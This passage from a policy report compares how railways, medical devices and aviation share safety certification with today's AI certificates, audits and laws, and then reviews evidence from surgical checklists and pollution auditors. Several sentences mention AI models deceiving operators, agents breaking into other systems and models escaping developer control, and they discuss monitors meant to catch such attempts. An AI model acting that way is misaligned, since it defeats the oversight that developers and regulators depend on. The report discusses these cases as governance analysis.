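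No one can confirm such rates by testing. By the rule of three, showing a rate below one in a billion hours takes about three billion hours without a failure, which is 600 years for that fleet. Engineers calculate the rate for hardware from the failure rates of its components. For software they use prescribed methods, and Hussain, Caritey and Barbosa list these for each safety integrity level in *WP6 State of the Art Risk Assessment and Certification for AI*. At level 0, the lowest, the railway software standard makes no recommendation about analysing the program as it runs. It recommends this analysis at levels 1 and 2 and highly recommends it at levels 3 and 4. Agreeing on a failure rate therefore depends on agreeing on engineering practice.

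An assessment made in one country can count in another. A second assessment body is not allowed to reopen a system that has already been accepted if the system will work under the same conditions and the first assessment used equivalent criteria for accepting risk. Where the conditions differ, the handbook *iESM Volume 2* has engineers establish that the original system is safe, list the differences and confirm that none of them adds an unacceptable risk. A pharmacy chain that wanted to use the hospital's AI assistant could argue in the same way, and the main difference to assess would be its lack of nurses.

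The EU also makes recognition depend on the quality of the assessor. If nobody abroad will rely on an assessment, the national safety authority can agree to relax some of the requirements for assessment bodies, but not those for competence, independence and impartiality.

The method has weaknesses that a critic of AI would recognise. The company proposing a change decides whether the change is significant, and so whether the full process applies. It usually also appoints the assessor, who may work inside the same organisation if sufficiently independent. The word "equivalent" also leaves room for the old disagreement about tolerable risk, since a French assessor could doubt that a limit derived from MEM is equivalent to GAME. Still, Britain kept the method after leaving the EU, and Risktec's *CSM-RA and EN 50126* notes that a British technical notice accepts compliance with EN 50126 and its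 companion standards as a way to fully meet the method's requirements.

### Medical devices: one audit, several decisions

The Medical Device Single Audit Program shares less across countries than the railways do. Regulators in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States began a pilot in 2014 and the full programme in 2017. One auditing organisation visits a manufacturer and checks how it designs, makes and monitors its products. The auditors apply ISO 13485, the international standard for quality management in medical devices, and the extra requirements of each participating country where the company sells. The five regulators jointly decide which organisations may audit, and observe some of them at work.

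Auditors grade every failure from 1 to 5 by a fixed rule, which makes it harder for one auditor to be lenient. A first failure in an area that directly affects the device, such as design, scores 3, and a repeated one scores 4. The auditor adds a point if the company had no written procedure, and another if it released faulty devices as a result, up to the maximum of 5. Auditors must warn the regulators within five working days if one failure is graded 5 or three are graded 4.

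Each regulator then decides how to use the report. Canada has required the audit since 2019 for all but the lowest-risk class of devices. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts the report in place of routine inspections, but still inspects when it suspects a problem and before approving the riskiest devices. Brazil and Japan can use it in place of some of their own inspections, and Australia considers it alongside other evidence. The European Union is only an observer and has its own auditors under its own law.

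This division of labour avoids most disputes about tolerable risk, because the auditors report whether the company investigates complaints about its pacemakers, which all five regulators want to know, and don't judge whether the pacemakers are safe enough. A company with excellent procedures can still make a device that one of the five rejects. A similar audit of the hospital assistant's supplier could establish whether it tracks reports of dangerous doses and acts on them. The regulator and the patients' group would both want to know that, but neither would learn how many dangerous doses there were.

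### Aviation: trust withdrawn

Aviation authorities have relied on each other more heavily than medical regulators have. The authority in the country where an airliner is designed approves the design by issuing a type certificate, which other authorities then validate. Under agreements such as the one between the United States and the EU, in force since 2011, the second authority concentrates on features that are new or especially risky, or where its rules differ, and accepts the first authority's findings on much of the rest.

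The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017, and other authorities, including those of China and the European Union, relied on that certificate when they validated the aircraft. A new function called MCAS could push the nose down automatically, based on readings from a single sensor. False readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people. China grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) a day later, and the FAA the day after that.

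The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, reported in October 2019 that Boeing had changed MCAS during development without keeping the certification documents up to date, and that the FAA had not been sufficiently aware of how the function worked. Boeing's own employees did much of the certification work on the FAA's behalf. European passengers were therefore relying on EASA, which relied on the FAA, which relied on Boeing, and Boeing's error passed through both regulators to the passengers.

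EASA responded by telling the FAA that it would review all of the MAX's design changes itself instead of relying on the FAA, and it ran its own test flights in 2020. The FAA cleared the aircraft in November 2020 and EASA in January 2021. EASA let pilots silence a false stall warning by pulling a circuit breaker, barred one kind of high-precision approach, and got Boeing to agree to make the aircraft more resilient to bad sensor data. Canada also did its own review and set its own conditions. In China, airlines did not carry passengers on the MAX again until January 2023.

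The mutual recognition agreement between the EU and the United States is still in force, and airlines still rely on it when they buy American aircraft. When the authorities lost confidence in the FAA's review, they could do a full review themselves because they had kept enough engineers of their own. A small country that had saved money by employing none could only have chosen whose review to believe. But the authorities used their right to refuse a certificate only after two crashes, so it limited the damage from a bad certificate and did not reveal that the certificate was bad.

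### Which of these conditions does AI meet?

All four arrangements depend on conditions that AI meets to varying degrees: products that change little after the examination, test or audit methods that everyone accepts, assessors whose competence someone checks, and each authority's right to refuse.

The condition AI meets least well is that the certified product stays the same. A Common Criteria certificate covers one version of a product and normally lasts five years, but Brundage and colleagues think an accurate audit finding about an AI company can become misleading "within days or weeks". Common Criteria already had trouble with software that runs on the supplier's servers, and its members published their first guidance for evaluating cloud products only in 2024.

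A certificate is easier to match to a downloadable model, because the model's weights are a fixed file that anyone can compare with the one the testers examined. A company could also promise to keep a certified version of its hospital assistant available unchanged for a year, but it would then have to leave known faults in place or have the assistant assessed again after each repair. Boeing's change to MCAS is a warning about updates, because it came while the aircraft was still in development, under closer supervision than most AI updates receive.

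Even when an AI model doesn't change, its behaviour is harder to know in advance than a railway signal's. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) compares AI with ordinary braking software, whose designers decide beforehand how the vehicle will respond to each sensor reading. An inspector can read those decisions, but an AI system makes its decisions in use, after certification, and may meet situations that nobody tested. According to Hussain and colleagues, the French railway tradition lets engineers who modify a familiar system concentrate on what differs from it, but requires them to justify everything about an innovative system from the beginning. Most uses of general-purpose AI have no proven predecessor except the people who did the job before.

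Agreed test methods exist for only some properties of AI. Testers can agree on how to count dangerous doses in 3,000 cases, much as laboratories agree on how to test a firewall against a profile, but they have no comparable method for deciding whether a model would deceive its operators. The history of Common Criteria suggests that even if everyone accepts the same general criteria, comparable results will also require a profile for each type of product. If such a profile takes a year or more to write, as the one for printers did, it would be better for it to describe a use than a model, which would be obsolete before the profile was finished.

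AI has the beginnings of a system for assessors. France's national testing laboratory, LNE, certifies the processes by which companies develop AI, which is closer to the medical device audit than to a type certificate. Auditors of the most capable models had no accreditation scheme when Brundage and colleagues proposed one in January 2026. They also wanted an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation, like the American board that oversees the auditors of listed companies. Under the computer security arrangement, national agencies reviewed every laboratory's work, but members still lost confidence in it above EAL2, so accreditation alone would probably not make two countries' AI audits interchangeable. The medical regulators' fixed grading rule and joint visits would be worth copying.

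Governments already have the right to refuse an AI certificate, since no treaty obliges them to accept one, but that right is harder to use than in aviation. An authority that stops trusting an airliner's certificate can ground the airliner, and a government can order a company to withdraw an AI service that runs on the company's servers. But a government cannot recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. It would have to refuse the certificate before the model's release, when it has the least evidence and no accident has yet given it a reason to refuse.

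## What do today's AI certificates, checklists and audits attest?

Most AI certificates, checklists and audits examine how a company manages its systems rather than whether a particular system is safe for a particular use. A hospital shopping for an AI assistant might receive a management certificate from one supplier, a European declaration of conformity from another and a link to a published safety framework from a third. These documents cover different things, and different people checked them.

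| Scheme | What it covers | Who sets the criteria | Who checks | Is "safe" defined? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A company's system for managing AI | An international committee; the company sets its own risk limits | An accredited certification body | No |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | A product with a stated purpose | EU law and, eventually, European standards | Usually the supplier, sometimes an outside body | No; remaining risk must be "acceptable" |
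| China's assessment and filing | A generative AI service open to the public | The state | The supplier, then the internet regulator | In effect, by 31 risks with pass marks |
| Singapore's AI Verify | One AI application | A government agency and its foundation | The company or a tester it hires | No, and there is no pass mark |
| California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act | A developer's published promises and reports | The developer, under headings set by law | State officials | Only "catastrophic risk" |
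| Illinois's SB 315 | The same | The same | An independent auditor, yearly from 2028 | Limited to catastrophic risk |
| White House accord | A developer's internal controls | The developer | An internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee | No |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | The most capable models and their developers | An industry body | Undecided | Undecided |
| Appia Foundation (drafting) | Models, systems, applications and processes | Member companies | Assessors who adopt its criteria | Not yet |

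### Certifying how a company is run

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is the international standard for managing AI inside an organisation. A company that wants the certificate writes an AI policy, gives named people responsibility for it, assesses the risks of its systems and their effects on people, and reviews its own performance. An annex lists 38 controls, such as recording where training data came from, and the company must justify leaving any of them out. A certification body then audits the company and returns every year during the certificate's three-year term.

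Under this standard, the company itself decides which risks are acceptable. Two suppliers of hospital assistants could both earn the certificate, even if one tolerated one dangerous dose per 1,000 recommendations and the other one per 100,000, as long as each assessed its risks the way it had said it would. The company also chooses which of its activities the certificate covers, so a buyer has to check that it covers the product she wants. Anthropic obtained the certificate in January 2025. The certificate shows that auditors found an orderly process for managing AI at the company, but it has no bearing on whether China's minister of state security was right to worry about Mythos.

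The single audit for medical devices also examines procedures, but each regulator then makes its own decision about the device itself, such as a pacemaker. Most countries have no such second step for AI, so a buyer may have only a certificate for the company.

### Assessing a system before people use it

The EU's AI Act regulates the product. Before selling a "high-risk" system, a supplier must put it through a conformity assessment, sign a declaration and add the CE mark, which toys and machinery also carry. High-risk systems include AI in products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices, and AI for certain uses in eight listed areas. Those uses include hiring, policing and the triage of emergency patients.

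The assessment covers risk management, training data, documentation, record-keeping, instructions for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Suppliers assess their own systems in seven of the eight listed areas. In the eighth, biometric systems such as face recognition, they may do so only if they follow official European standards. Otherwise they need a notified body, an examiner that a national government has approved. AI in a medical device goes through the device's usual procedure, so an outside examiner would probably look at the hospital's assistant if it recommended doses.

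The EU AI Act requires the remaining risk to be "acceptable" and the accuracy "appropriate", and the supplier is the first to judge both. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the European Commission's request, and these are meant to turn such words into things an engineer can check. A supplier that follows one is presumed to comply with the matching part of the law, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Conformity Assessment Guide* (2025) explains. The presumption takes effect only when the Commission lists the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

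The committee writing the standards was due to finish in spring 2025, but it released the first draft, on quality management, for public comment only that October. It then adopted faster procedures and aimed to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026. The duties on high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, largely because companies had no standards to work to, and legislators settled on 2 December 2027 for the eight listed areas and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. The CE mark for high-risk AI systems is therefore still mostly planned rather than in use.

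General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, fall outside this procedure. Their developers have had separate duties since August 2025, and those with the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risk. Most large developers have signed a voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply. Under the code, each company defines its own risk levels and decides which are acceptable, much as under the Seoul commitments. Unlike under those commitments, the Commission can demand information and impose fines.

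China's filing process comes closest to a test that a system can fail. Any company whose generative AI service could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file with the internet regulator before offering the service to the public in mainland China. The company can do the assessment itself or hire someone, and it usually uses the national standard with the 31 risks. Officials then review the documents and ask the model their own questions. By spring 2025, the regulator had listed more than 300 services that had completed the process.

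A Chinese filing therefore attests to more than an ISO certificate does, because someone outside the company has questioned the actual model. But only two of the 31 risks concern inaccurate or unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medical information. The 90% pass mark is too loose for clinical use. If a company samples 1,000 answers, the model can pass with 100 that contain a listed risk. The hospital's safety board, which tolerates 1 dangerous dose in 1,000, could learn very little from a pass.

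### A report without a verdict

Under Singapore's AI Verify, which the government launched in 2022, a company answers questions about its process for one AI application, supplies documents to support the answers, and runs software tests for fairness, robustness and how well it can explain the application's outputs. The software then compiles a report, but there is no pass mark. The questions follow eleven principles, one of which is safety. For the safety principle, the company mainly has to show that it assessed the risks and dealt with those it found. The scheme's operators state that a report does not guarantee that the application is safe or free from bias.

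This limited claim is useful to parties who define safety differently. A buyer who cares about fairness can look up the fairness results and apply her own limit, as the research team and the safety board did with the 3,000 trials. But the company usually does its own testing and need not show anyone the results.

Singapore has also published crosswalks, which match items in AI Verify to items in other frameworks. It developed one with the American standards agency NIST in 2023 for NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, and later produced another for ISO/IEC 42001. A company that has answered an AI Verify question about who is accountable for an application can find the matching NIST item and reuse the answer.

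Two items on the same subject can make different demands. Under "robustness", one framework might call for testing a model on slightly blurred images, and another for testing it on images that an attacker has altered. Passing the attacker test is substantial evidence that a model can handle blur, but passing the blur test is almost no evidence that it can withstand attacks. The attacker test can therefore safely stand in for the blur test but not the reverse, and a table that only lists the items side by side doesn't show this.

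Risk limits cause a similar problem. One item in NIST's framework is about showing that a system's remaining risk stays within the organisation's risk tolerance, which NIST deliberately leaves each organisation to set. A company in Singapore and a hospital in Ohio could match every item and still have accepted very different risks. Mappings save paperwork, which matters to a small supplier, but they are better at matching headings than at matching thresholds.

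### Holding companies to their own promises

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. Before releasing a new model, a developer must publish a report that summarises its risk assessments and states how far outside evaluators took part. It must tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. As *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes it, the state lets companies design their own practices because they hold much of the expertise, but makes them disclose the evidence and gives public bodies the means to verify it. This is meant to produce enough evidence to write better rules later.

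Under SB 53, a model poses a catastrophic risk if it could foreseeably contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. A hospital assistant that killed 1,000 patients with dangerous doses, one at a time, would not meet this definition, so a developer could fully comply with SB 53 without giving the hospital any of the safety information it needed.

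New York's RAISE Act follows the same pattern and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, and a new office inside the state's financial regulator will oversee developers. Illinois's SB 315, which also starts in 2027, goes furthest by requiring large developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. According to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* by the Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for such laws, SB 315 also sets rules for auditors' access and for keeping and publishing the results. The coalition compares the auditors to the accounting firms that sign off company finances. California has passed two further laws to set standards for AI auditors and register them, and Virginia is studying whether to license them.

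An accountant checks a company's books against accounting rules that the company didn't write, but in the three states, the main document an auditor or official can hold an AI company to is the company's own framework. A vague framework is hard to violate, so companies have a reason to write one.

The White House accord, which six companies signed on 29 September 2026, has the same difficulty, and no law backs it. Its four layers of control are company monitoring, an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee. According to the National Law Review, the monitoring should track models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and cover cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats and models that hack or enter systems in unintended ways.

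Banks have used similar layers for years. The accord has no rules on who qualifies as an auditor, how independent the auditor must be, what methods to use or what to report. Business Standard's *US AI accord* also found no common auditor or single testing method.

Under the text quoted in Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary*, the auditor assesses whether controls "are operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. Suppose a company designs a monitor to catch one in ten attempts by agents to break into other systems. If the monitor catches one in ten, the auditor can truthfully report that it is operating as intended. The audit would reveal a monitor that had stopped working, but not necessarily one that was never good enough. An auditor could also satisfy the accord with an examination at any of the four assurance levels, the lowest of which involves a few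 weeks of outside testing.

Some of this may change soon. On 3 December the administration met the signatories and announced deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company is to form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each board committee aims to have met by then to review compliance. The deadline for hiring auditors therefore falls a month before the minimum standards are due. According to the accord, it may later make sense to turn the four layers into law.

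### Who will write the criteria?

The lack of agreed criteria has already caused trouble in the United States. In June 2026 the government withdrew public access to Anthropic's model Fable over security fears, and OpenAI limited another model to a small set of companies, reportedly at the government's request. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, complained in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that nobody, including the officials, knew what a company had to do to get approval. OpenAI had an obvious interest in a quicker answer, but when a government refuses approval without criteria, the company doesn't know what to fix and other governments have nothing to adopt or dispute.

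Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been planning a body to fill the gap, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would be an industry group without government oversight, and the companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or in early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). They had not announced a launch by early December.

The companies had first wanted federal oversight. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026) reports that the White House considered a joint public and private regulator and drafted an order, but the plan stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia objected. Officials then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves. The authority the companies now plan would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, specify how companies should carry out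 their voluntary commitments, and decide who is qualified to audit them. The accord left roughly these matters open.

Its planners still have to define a "frontier" model and decide whether the authority should test models itself, given that the government's CAISI already does. They did not expect the first round of assessments to include Meta or many developers of open models, though these could come under the standards later if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry fear that the authority could become a barrier to competitors, particularly those that release open models. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports a related worry from Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission. He said he was "deeply suspicious" after Anthropic's chief executive proposed a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could coordinate on safety.

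The standards authority planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic is modelled on FINRA, the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). But the law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join FINRA, and a federal agency supervises it and can overturn its decisions. The AI authority would at first have neither compulsory membership nor federal supervision. A critic who distrusts the three companies would therefore be relying on rules the companies wrote for auditors the companies approved.

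The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source software projects, launched the Appia Foundation in June 2026 with 13 founding members (Linux Foundation, 2026). They include the model developers Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, industrial users such as Siemens and Mastercard, the testing company Nemko and the insurance firm Armilla AI. Appia turns obligations that already exist in standards, laws and contracts into criteria that an assessor can check, rather than writing another set of principles. One layer of its specifications covers what is required, and another covers how to evaluate it.

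The specifications are modular, so each organisation uses only the parts that match its role. In an example from Nemko Digital (2026), a company that configures an AI tool for recruitment would have to show that its configuration meets the criteria, but would not have to reassess the underlying language model. For this to work, all the organisations involved have to agree on which part of the system a piece of evidence refers to, who is responsible for that part, and a definition of "good" for it that is specific enough to test.

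Appia has not published such criteria yet. It has released a white paper explaining the design. According to Nemko's account of the roadmap, a fuller version and detailed specifications were due in August 2026, but the Appia Foundation says in its FAQ that the specifications are still in draft. It has also left open whether it will run certification schemes itself. Its members write the specifications, so the companies under assessment and the firms that sell assessments will both contribute. Appia plans an advisory board for academics, governments and civil society.

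### Reusing evidence along the supply chain

Appia's main idea is to pass evidence along the whole chain, so that companies building on a model, and their customers, can use the model developer's evidence. Each party remains accountable for its own part and its own use. Appia treats conformity as a technical result, not a legal status, so a regulator still decides whether the evidence satisfies the law.

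The rule about accountability matters because evidence holds only under the conditions in which someone gathered it. Suppose a developer shows that its model misreads a patient's list of medicines in at most 1 case in 1,000, when it sees the whole record. The hospital's software cuts long records short, which affects 5% of patients. The developer's evidence covers the other 95%. For the rest the hospital has no evidence, and in the worst case the model misreads every one of them. The most the hospital can claim about its error rate is

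0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 1 ≈ 0.051

or about 1 in 20. Reusing the developer's figure of 1 in 1,000 for every patient would have been a serious mistake.

The hospital can repair this cheaply by testing only what is different. If it tries 300 shortened records and finds no errors, the rate for those patients is probably below 1%. The overall figure becomes

0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.01 ≈ 0.00145

or about 1 in 690. Without the developer's evidence, the hospital would have needed about 2,070 clean cases to support the same figure. Pass-through saved it most of the work, but only because somebody at the hospital knew that the software shortened records.

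The calculation also depends on the developer passing on its numbers and test conditions. The hospital could not have done it if it had been told only that the system "conforms". *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, from OpenAI, one of Appia's founders, lists what assessments of the most capable models increasingly need to disclose: the system tested, the tools it could use, the methods for drawing out its abilities, the resources available and the checks on the results. With all of this, a hospital could tell much more easily whether the developer's test resembled its own use. The most important thing for Appia to settle in its drafts is probably whether its criteria will require that much detail to be passed down the chain.

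China already has a simple form of pass-through. A company that builds an app on a model that has completed the filing can usually register the app with a local office instead of repeating the full assessment, and it must display the model's name and filing number. This spares small companies a long procedure and lets users trace the app back to the model. But the earlier assessment covered the model's answers in general, so it may not have considered a particular use, such as an app that gives those answers to nurses on a night shift.

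Errors can also pass down the chain as easily as good evidence. Boeing's mistake reached European passengers through two regulators, and a flaw in a popular model's assessment could reach thousands of products at once. When the original evidence turns out to be wrong, someone has to tell all the downstream users, but the model's developer may not know who they are.

### Certification as a common layer

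*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) argues in detail that certification can help different countries' AI rules work together. Companies face a confusing number of rules, including more than 1,400 international standards on AI and related matters. Governments have different priorities and will resist uniform law, but they all need a way to know that a system meets their requirements, and accredited examiners could provide it. A shared core of standards would produce the evidence, and each country would add its own requirements. The report compares this to the internet's basic protocols, which let different networks exchange data because they fix only a few things.

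To build the common layer, standards bodies would first map the existing frameworks onto each other. They would then pair a certificate for the company's management, such as ISO/IEC 42001, with one for the product. The international networks of accreditation bodies, which already help countries recognise each other's laboratories, would extend their work to AI. Governments would create demand by favouring certified systems when they buy. The report adds that certificates protect regulators politically, since an official who relied on an accredited examiner is easier to defend than one who relied on the supplier.

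The argument has supporters with a stake in it. Google's charitable arm paid for the report, and Google later helped found Appia, which Shank now directs, though Faveri and colleagues declared no conflicts of interest. Their argument can still be judged on its merits, and the measures they propose for this are formal adoption by regulators, mutual recognition agreements, the share of cross-border systems with accredited certificates, and lower costs for small companies.

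Companies in many countries hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, and accreditation for the bodies that issue them is under way. But the European committee wrote a separate quality management standard for the AI Act, because ISO/IEC 42001 helps a company meet its own objectives, while the Act is meant to protect the health, safety and rights of other people. A company with the ISO certificate has a head start on the European requirements but is not presumed to comply with them. So the most obvious candidate for a shared core of requirements has not become one in the EU, the largest market that regulates AI products.

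Agreement has spread more easily among governments that already wanted similar things. New York and Illinois borrowed much of California's approach, so a developer can write one framework and adjust it for all three. California's law also lets the state accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least as strict. This saves developers work, but the three states share a narrow idea of catastrophe and would probably have accepted much the same evidence without a certificate.

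The comparison with the internet is of limited help. Two networks can exchange a packet of data without agreeing on whether its contents are true, and either side can see whether it arrived, but an AI certificate is useful only if the recipient believes what it reports. The report's example from nanotechnology is closer. A European project called NanoDefine developed methods for deciding whether a material counts as a nanomaterial, and built them into tools that companies could use. The European Commission had already recommended a definition based on the size of a material's particles, so everyone knew what to measure, though measuring it was difficult. For AI, California's definition of catastrophic risk and China's 31 risks are both precise enough to build tests on, but they hardly overlap.

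Much of the required evidence overlaps. A supplier selling the hospital's assistant in Paris, Singapore and Shanghai would need to identify the version it was selling, document its training data and test its answers in all three places. Appia or a mapping could plausibly let it do that work once. It would still need a separate decision in each place, and no common certificate could yet replace any of them. The AI Act lets the EU authorise assessment bodies in countries with which it has an agreement, so a wider arrangement is legally possible, but the parties would first have to negotiate it.

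## Do checklists and third-party audits make things safer?

Most AI certificates and audits are too new for anyone to have measured whether they prevent harm. Hospitals and environmental regulators have used checklists and auditors for longer, and researchers have compared outcomes with and without them. Some studies found large benefits, and others found almost none.

### The surgical checklist

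In 2008 the World Health Organization published a 19-item safety checklist for surgery. It has the operating team stop before the anaesthetic, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the room. Each time, members confirm items aloud, such as the patient's identity, the timing of antibiotics and the sponge count.

Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested the checklist in eight hospitals, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. They followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced it and 3,955 afterwards. Deaths in hospital fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with a major complication fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

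The study had no comparison group of hospitals without the checklist, so something else might have caused the improvement. The study took less than a year, which makes a general trend an unlikely explanation. But the staff knew about the study, and people often work more carefully when they know they are being observed.

Results from individual hospitals support different explanations of how the checklist works. At one hospital, the share of patients who got antibiotics at the right time rose from 30% to 96%, and wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%, as one would expect if the list works by reminding people. At another, 94% of patients were already receiving all six of the steps that the researchers tracked. That share did not change, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. Perhaps the teams talked to each other more, which the researchers could not measure, or perhaps the staff took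 more care because they were being watched.

Ontario provided a much larger test when it made hospitals report publicly, from July 2010, how often they used a surgical checklist. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared the three months before the checklist with three months after it at 101 hospitals, covering more than 200,000 operations. After adjustment for differences between patients, the death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant. The checklist may still have saved some lives. The result is compatible with a fall of up to a fifth in the odds of death, but not with the near-halving in the eight hospitals.

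### Why did Ontario gain so little?

Ontario had less room to improve because its death rate before the checklist was already lower than the eight hospitals' rate after it. This was partly because six in ten of the Ontario operations were outpatient procedures and a fifth were eye operations. Urbach and colleagues also took complications from administrative records, which miss some, while the eight hospitals had trained staff collecting data. This difference in data collection cannot explain the different results for deaths, which are hard to miss.

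The teams may also not have used the list. Ontario's hospitals reported using it in at least 98% of operations after June 2010, but nobody checked those reports. For *Surgical safety checklist compliance process as a moral hazard* (2024), Facey, Baxter and colleagues later watched 51 operations at a large Ontario teaching hospital. Nurses often ticked every box before the operation began. The teams rarely held the final debriefing, but the debriefing boxes were always ticked when nurses showed the researchers the screen. An unticked box led to an error report weeks later, and many nurses believed the software would not let them finish a chart with "no" in it.

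Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, compared video of 45 gynaecological operations at a Danish hospital with the patients' records. The records showed that teams had completed 89% of the checklist items, but the video showed 47%. The researchers counted an item in the video only if someone said it aloud at the right time, so a nurse who silently checked a patient's allergies got no credit. Even so, anyone relying on the records would have been badly misled about what happened in the operating room.

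Lucian Leape, a former surgeon who wrote the editorial published with the Ontario study, blamed the way the hospitals introduced the checklist. In PSNet's *In Conversation With… Lucian Leape, MD* (2015), he said the point is to make everyone in the room feel responsible for safety, which takes training and a surgeon who listens. He contrasted Ontario with a Michigan project to prevent infections from intravenous lines. The Michigan hospitals trained staff and collected data for five months before starting, and each chief executive had to sign a commitment.

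Leape admitted to a strong bias in favour of checklists, and his explanation has a weakness. If every disappointing result is blamed on poor use of the checklist, no result could count against the checklist itself. Of the 101 Ontario hospitals, 97 did run some kind of educational programme.

Randomised trials would help to settle this, and *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, describes two. In an Indian hospital that randomised 700 patients, deaths fell but the overall complication rate did not. In two Norwegian hospitals, surgical specialties adopted the checklist in random order, and complications fell. But the Norwegian researchers excluded the quarter of checklist operations in which the team had not followed the list. If teams skip it mostly in emergencies, excluding those operations makes the checklist look more effective than it is.

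The checklist probably helps teams that use it, but Ontario's experience suggests that ordering hospitals to report that they use it achieves little by itself. An AI developer that fills in a list of safety tests before each release could easily end up in the same position as the nurses, particularly if the release date is fixed and only "yes" lets the release go ahead.

### Auditors who told the truth

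Ontario's ministry relied on hospitals' own reports, but the Indian state of Gujarat used outside auditors and still got false reports. Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential have had to hire a private auditor, who measures their emissions three times a year and reports to the state regulator. Each audit team could inspect at most 15 plants a year, an audit firm could inspect the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their licences.

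Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants. For half of them, chosen at random, they changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- Auditors received a flat fee from a central pool instead of payment from the plant.
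- Engineering colleges measured the same pollutants again, unannounced, for a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to these back-checks earned more.

At the other plants, which carried on as before, audits showed about 85% of pollution readings within the legal limit, while back-checks showed 56%. The readings that auditors had invented were easy to spot because they clustered just below the limit. For soot and dust, 73% of audit readings fell there, compared with only 19% of back-checks. A plant could buy an audit for as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200), which was less than the cost of taking the samples, so some auditors had evidently not taken them.

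The changes cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked in both groups at the same time reported more honestly on the plants in the new system, so the improvement did not come simply from attracting better auditors. The plants then reduced their pollution. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was lower by 0.21 standard deviations, a measure of how widely readings vary. The biggest cuts came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties.

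A few extremely dirty plants in the old system account for part of the average, which falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the highest readings. The share of readings within the limit barely rose. The researchers made all the changes at once, so they can't say how much each one contributed. But reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that the pay had an effect of its own.

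This is the strongest evidence in the field that auditors can make something safer, and it concerns their incentives more than their skills. Auditors with the same licences and instruments gave different answers depending on who chose and paid them.

### Approved and unsafe

On 2 September 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in flight, probably because fuel had reached a hot air duct. All 14 people on board died. In the years before the accident, the manufacturer, BAE Systems, had completed a safety case on the aircraft for the Ministry of Defence, which was meant to find that kind of hazard. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss.

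Haddon-Cave found that the people involved assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for some 30 years, so preparing its safety case became a paperwork exercise. BAE left about 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified" and did not make this clear to its customer. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported the result without properly reading the reports. A safety case lets critics challenge individual steps of its argument, but only if they read it. Haddon-Cave wanted shorter documents, written mainly by the people who operate the equipment, and proposed calling them "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming the equipment was safe.

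The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made breast implants that carried the CE mark. For years it filled many of them with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved gel, and hundreds of thousands of women received its implants. TÜV Rheinland, the German body that certified PIP's quality system, visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008. It announced every visit in advance, never examined the business records and never ordered tests on an implant. French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010.

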